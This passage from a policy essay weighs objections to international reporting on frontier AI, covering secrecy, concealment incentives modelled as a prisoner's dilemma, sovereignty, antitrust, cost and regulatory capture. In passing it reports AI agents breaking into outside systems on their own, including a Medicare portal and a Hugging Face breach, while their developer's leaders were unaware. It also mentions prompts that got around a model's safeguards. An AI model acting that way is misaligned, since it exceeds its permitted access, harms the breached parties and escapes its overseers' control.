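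A body that pooled such reports would be an obvious target for theft, and each extra recipient would add to the risk of a leak. If 20 governments received a report and each had a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 33%.

The US government is secretive even about how it reviews models, so it is unlikely to send their test scores to a foreign regulator. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a classified process for deciding which models it covers, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reported that the White House discussed a review framework with the largest companies in August but had no plan to publish the details.

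But much of the information other governments need is not very secret. To check the Medicare portal, Australian officials needed to know that an agent had been inside it, roughly when, and how it got in, but not how OpenAI had trained the agent.

For more sensitive material, a company could give its own regulator the full version and publish a redacted one. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, would let developers redact their public reports to protect "security, trade secrets, and proprietary information". Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues in a critique with the same title that these categories could cover almost anything. The annual audit in OpenAI's plan would not solve this, because the auditor would check whether the company followed its own safety framework, not whether its redactions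 were justified. Khan proposes that a regulator hold the unredacted version and that someone settle disputes over redactions.

OpenAI's blueprint also weakens the objection about trade secrets. It proposes that developers share measurements of recursive self-improvement, which are among their most commercially sensitive data, with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If a company can share these with its own government, its objection is to who else would receive them, not to reporting itself.

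The secrecy objection is therefore fairly weak for incident alerts and chip totals. It is much stronger for test results from an unreleased model, and stronger still for military systems. Any realistic agreement would exempt military work, as the UN panel's mandate does. A government could then hide a training run by moving it to a defence laboratory, and records of chip sales would not reveal the move.

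### A rival that conceals

If either the United States or China reported honestly and the other didn't, the honest country would reveal its progress and learn nothing reliable in return. Companies face the same problem with each other. An article on the legal site Lawfare argues that past calls for a pause in AI development failed because no laboratory could be confident that the others would follow.

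An example shows why good intentions are not enough. Suppose states A and B each choose whether to report honestly or conceal. Benefits are in arbitrary units, with A's listed first.

| | B reports | B conceals |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A conceals | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B reports, A gets 4 by concealing and 3 by reporting. If B conceals, A gets 1 by concealing and 0 by reporting. A therefore gains 1 by concealing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, both conceal and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both reported.

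Verification can change the result. If p is the chance of catching a state that conceals and F is the penalty it then pays, concealment pays unless:

p × F > 1

If a false report has a 50% chance of being detected, the penalty has to be more than 2 times the gain from cheating to deter it. With a 5% chance, it has to be more than 20 times the gain. Inspectors can catch a false chip count more easily than a false capability score, so an agreement on chips could work with a much smaller penalty.

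No court could impose such a penalty on the United States or China. The most realistic punishment is for the other state to stop reporting. Honest exchange is worth 3 a year to each state and mutual concealment is worth 1, so each would lose 2 a year if the exchange ended. It would take ten years of that loss to equal a penalty of 20.

A state that expects the exchange to last has more to lose. Suppose each state reports until it catches the other concealing, and then conceals forever. Let d be how much a state values next year's benefit compared with this year's. Honest reporting is then the better choice if the yearly chance of detection is at least:

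(1 − d) / 2d

If a state values next year's benefit at 90% of this year's, a detection rate of about 6% is enough to deter concealment. If it values next year's benefit at 50%, the detection rate must also be 50%. Below one-third, even certain detection would not deter concealment. A government that expects the race to end within about a year has little reason to care about later exchanges. The objection is therefore strongest when leaders believe a decisive breakthrough is close, which is also when their rivals would most want honest information.

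The model leaves out a lot:

- The states are equal in the model, but Parrack estimates that the US has about nine times as much compute as China. The two would not gain or lose the same amounts from an exchange.
- Each state has only two choices. A real government could report its chips honestly and hide its best model.
- The inspectors never make mistakes. If they wrongly accused one of the states with a 5% chance each year, an honest exchange would last only 20 years on average.
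- Governments know the truth about their own developers. OpenAI's leaders did not know what their agents were doing in early July, so a state could send a false report in good faith.

The model also omits the risk that concealment poses to the state doing it. A secret project gets less outside criticism, and if it lost control of an AI system, its own country could suffer as much as any other. If this risk reduced the benefit of concealing alone from 4 to 2.5, each state would do best to report as long as it expected the other to report. Mutual concealment would still be stable, so the two states would need a way to build trust.

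OpenAI's blueprint makes the related argument that competitive pressure could intensify without shared measurements of recursive self-improvement. A state that can't see its rival's progress may assume the worst and speed up. This seems right, although accurate information could also be alarming. The best reply to the objection is to begin reporting with facts that are hard to fake and that states and firms lose little by revealing, such as chip totals and incidents that the victim can confirm.

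### Sovereignty and distrust of global bodies

The United States has repeatedly rejected global governance of AI. In September 2025, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the US opposed all efforts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). In another statement to the UN that year, the US called attempts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" and said that governance must respect national sovereignty. Kratsios rejected global governance again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that AI could not lead to a brighter future under bureaucracies and centralised control (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

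Most UN members have no frontier developer, so a global body could let them write rules whose costs would fall mainly on American companies. American voters could not remove its officials, and China would have a say in its decisions. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the US administration complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

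However, reporting does not require centralised control, because each government could collect reports under its own law and decide what to pass on. In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyber threats, physical infrastructure and deepfakes. The Medicare breach would fall within these areas. Helberg also said the administration had not decided how to proceed.

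The US government already gathers some of the information domestically. In May, it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before a release, but rules out any mandatory licence. Tanner and colleagues note that it is unclear whether this access will contribute to tests by CAISI, the American testing institute. If it doesn't, CAISI could have little to share even if the White House wanted it to.

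The United States also runs its own international scheme, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. In July, the department invited bids for a platform that would check the origin of chips and critical minerals and speed their shipment, beginning with Panama's ports and customs. The platform is meant for trade, but by tracking chips across borders it could serve some of the functions of an international chip register. American officials evidently accept some international record-keeping when Washington chooses the members and the purpose.

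#### China's position

China supports global governance of AI in principle. When the Security Council discussed AI again on 23 September 2026, China called for shared global governance and the United States rejected international controls, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also described the two countries as divided over whether AI needs global guardrails or should be left largely to market forces.

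China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025 with a tentative headquarters in Shanghai. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, none of them Western. Tanner and colleagues report that experts at a July forum saw it more as an optics exercise than as a source of clear commitments. China presents it as a way to help countries build their own AI, a demand that a reporting system would not meet. In the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue, governments ranked help with building capacity first, whereas most other groups ranked safety first.

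China's support for global governance has therefore required little of it so far. Beijing joined neither the September call nor the Paris declaration. Some domestic signs are encouraging. Participants in the July forum said that Chinese AI law uses the same broad categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) as the international safety reports. On 14 September, Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, which updated their classification of risks, according to the state-run Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). Shared categories would make a common form easier to write, but they don't show that China would fill it in honestly.

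American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither step created an exchange of reports. Participants in the July forum concluded that distrust still limits cooperation, and they expected little from the UN unless the two countries first worked together on specific problems. The participants suggested two: responding to incidents involving openly available models, and reporting on systemic risk in finance. Financial reporting looks more promising, since the two countries' regulators already meet at the Financial Stability Board.

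#### The June restriction on Anthropic's models

The main threat to the sovereignty of America's allies this summer came from the US government. Within days of Anthropic publicly releasing Fable 5 in June, the US Department of Commerce sent the company an export control directive. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic took the directive to mean that only American nationals could use Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The company could not reliably determine its users' nationalities, so it disabled both models for everyone.

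The EU had just negotiated access to Mythos 5 for ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, so that European defenders could look for flaws in their software. Within a week, more than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restriction. On 30 June, a limited group of US government organisations and Anthropic's partners regained access to Mythos 5. Fable 5 returned the next day with stronger safeguards.

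Allied governments had mixed reactions, but the episode strengthened the case in Europe for building alternatives to American AI. Many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, according to participants in the July forum. Some also said that companies were turning to Chinese models where American ones were harder to get or more expensive.

Officials issued the directive because researchers had shown that certain prompts could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could reproduce the same demonstration of an exploit. Officials might have known this before they acted if several developers had shared their test results. But the episode also gives developers a new reason to conceal similar flaws, since reporting one could get their best model shut down worldwide. A reporting law would need to set out when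 the government can use a report to restrict a model and how the company can challenge the decision.

The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle such disputes. The EU would probably welcome one. At the Global Dialogue in July, it said that recent developments in frontier AI had shown the importance of timely information-sharing and preparation across borders.

A club of allies would still leave out China. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails but needs both the United States and China on board. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), published in March, argues that rapid progress on global governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. It recommends that governments prepare treaty texts and agree on "red lines" in advance. The Hugging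 Face breach was evidently not serious enough to change the United States' position, which was the same at the Security Council two months later as it had been a year before. It would be sensible to have a reporting form and a list of contacts ready in case a worse crisis occurs.

### Legal exposure and competition law

A company that reports its own failure may give plaintiffs evidence to use against it. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face breach, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The plaintiffs allege that it violated the state's computer fraud law and that it can't use the agents' acting on their own as a defense. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A cautious lawyer at either company would advise saying as little as possible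 until the facts were clear, which may be long after other governments needed to know.

National rules that protect a report, but not the conduct it describes, would answer most of this objection if the report stayed in one country. If a regulator sent it to regulators in 20 other countries, people could try to use it in each of those legal systems, and California's exemption from its public records law would not bind a court in Brazil. In international aviation, accident investigations under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention aim to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and states restrict the release of records such as cockpit voice recordings. Countries in an AI reporting system could promise similar protection for the reports they receive, and the sender could withhold reports from any country that broke its promise.

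Companies do not seem to need more protection than this. OpenAI's blueprint accepts that developers should remain accountable for severe harms and rejects "blanket safe harbors".

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from joint safety tests and information sharing, even when these would clearly be beneficial. The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company that loses a private case can owe three times the damages. Anthropic has asked for clearer rules on how companies may work together on safety standards, according to another Lawfare article.

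Antitrust risk arises when companies exchange information with each other, not when they send a regulator a report that the law requires, because such a report is not an agreement with a competitor. The risk depends on what they exchange. Three developers who tell each other about a prompt that defeats their safeguards learn nothing useful for setting prices. But if they tell each other that they will each cut research by a third next quarter, they may all release fewer models and charge more, whatever their reasons. According to the first Lawfare article, even a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe might violate antitrust law.

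Some critics suspect that companies are exaggerating the antitrust obstacle. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Reporting certainly doesn't require a broad exemption. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission responded to a similar worry about cybersecurity by stating that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. A similar statement for AI could cover the threat intelligence, testing methods, lessons from incidents and best practices that OpenAI lists in its blueprint. Other competition authorities, such as the European Commission, would have to issue their own, since an American statement would not bind them.

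Competitors could use each other's research budgets and plans for future training runs to limit competition, so companies should send those only to governments, as Kolt and colleagues proposed. If governments want the industry to slow down, they can order it to, instead of exempting a private agreement from competition law.

### Cost and duplicate duties

From January, a large developer could have to send separate notices about a single break-in to the EU, California and New York, in a week when the people who understand the break-in should be containing it. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, calls a patchwork of rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and wants a single federal law that overrides state laws. An international reporting form could easily add to that patchwork.

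Expense is a weak objection for the leading companies. If reporting and auditing cost a developer $10 million a year, that would be 0.02% of $50 billion in revenue. Skilled staff are scarcer than money, and an engineer who spends a week rewriting an incident report for a fourth authority has a week less to fix the flaw that caused the incident.

OpenAI's blueprint also proposes that Congress replace state laws on frontier safety with a federal one. The tests and definitions behind the proposed federal system mostly don't exist yet, and Khan warns that if Congress removed the state laws first, developers could go for years with fewer duties than they have now. As an example of how long definitions can take, Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

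No international body can override national laws, so the simplest way for an international system to reduce duplication is to add no new form. A developer would file the report its own country requires, and the regulator would send a copy or a short extract abroad. Officials would then match one country's categories to another's. California and New York have already coordinated their definitions of an AI incident, according to Tanner and colleagues, so such matching should be manageable for a small group of countries. OpenAI similarly wants audit standards that would let one audit satisfy several jurisdictions.

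This answers the objection well where a national reporting duty already exists. It does less for information that no law requires, such as the share of research that AI leads, because some country has to be the first to impose the cost of reporting it. Governments listen to complaints about cost. This summer, the EU delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months.

### Rules that shut out others

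David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan for legislation "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The term means that a regulator ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. The suspicion is reasonable because a large company can afford auditors and lobbyists, and it gains if a rule it already meets keeps a smaller rival out of the market. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *Is AI really getting out of control?* that governments should take Anthropic's warning about AI seriously, but not use it as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

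Comparing what large companies ask for with what they resist is one way to test the charge, and OpenAI's blueprint is detailed enough for this.

| Subject | What OpenAI asks for | The limit it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release | CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests missed a deadline |
| Transparency | Public safety frameworks and reports | Companies could redact trade secrets and proprietary information |
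| Incidents | A duty to report critical safety incidents | The duty covers deployed models |
| AI research by AI | Measurements for CAISI, which outside assessors would check | CAISI would first have to develop the methods, working with developers |
| State laws | A federal law that builds on them | It would replace state laws on the same risks |
| Other countries | Compatible rules and trusted channels | The partners would be democracies |

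These requests would impose real duties on OpenAI, which counts against the simplest version of Sacks's charge. The limits mostly protect its freedom to release models and decide what the public sees. The limit on incident reporting is the most damaging, because a duty that covers only deployed models would probably have missed the Hugging Face breach, which mainly involved a research prototype. OpenAI published the blueprint before the breach, and its later support for a stronger SB 53 suggests it may now accept a wider duty.

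Companies also disagree about how much power the government should have. Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, according to Khan, Anthropic proposed a testing system modelled on aviation that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed. That would give a regulator much more power over both newcomers and Anthropic itself.

At the G7 summit in June, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for a US-led coalition to set binding rules for frontier AI, according to the German Marshall Fund. The coalition would also have kept advanced chips from adversaries, which would help to shut out Chinese competitors. But the commitments their companies signed at the White House on 29 September, along with Meta, xAI and Nvidia, were only voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

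In the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, keep them from hacking into other systems, and have outsiders assess their controls. An independent committee of each company's board would review internal reports on progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers this form of self-regulation "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions open. One of those questions for a foreign government is whether anyone outside the company will see the results, since a report that goes only to the company's board would not have helped Australia.

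*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy of the White House framework. A startup can't prepare for a review whose rules it has never read. Khan adds that audits and tests before release could act as a "tollbooth" for a startup building its first frontier model. In its blueprint, OpenAI promises to avoid unnecessary barriers but does not specify where the threshold would be or who would pay.

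Audits would probably add little to a developer's costs if the threshold for requiring them depended on compute. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, that costs roughly $138 million, so a $1 million audit would add less than 1%. The audit would add a much larger percentage for a company that reached the same capabilities cheaply, for instance by copying a stronger model. If a threshold covered such companies, the government could pay for their first audit.

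Delay and secret rules are more serious barriers to new competitors than fees. Under a licensing system, a regulator could keep a new competitor waiting for months, while a duty to report would let the competitor release its model as soon as it had filed. Reporting is therefore one of the least exclusionary ways to regulate frontier AI, provided that governments publish the rules and give smaller companies a say in writing them. Sacks's objection has more force against other parts of Amodei's plan, such as the government's power to block training. But the proposed wait before using a much stronger model for research would first affect the company with the strongest model, which in November may well have been Anthropic.
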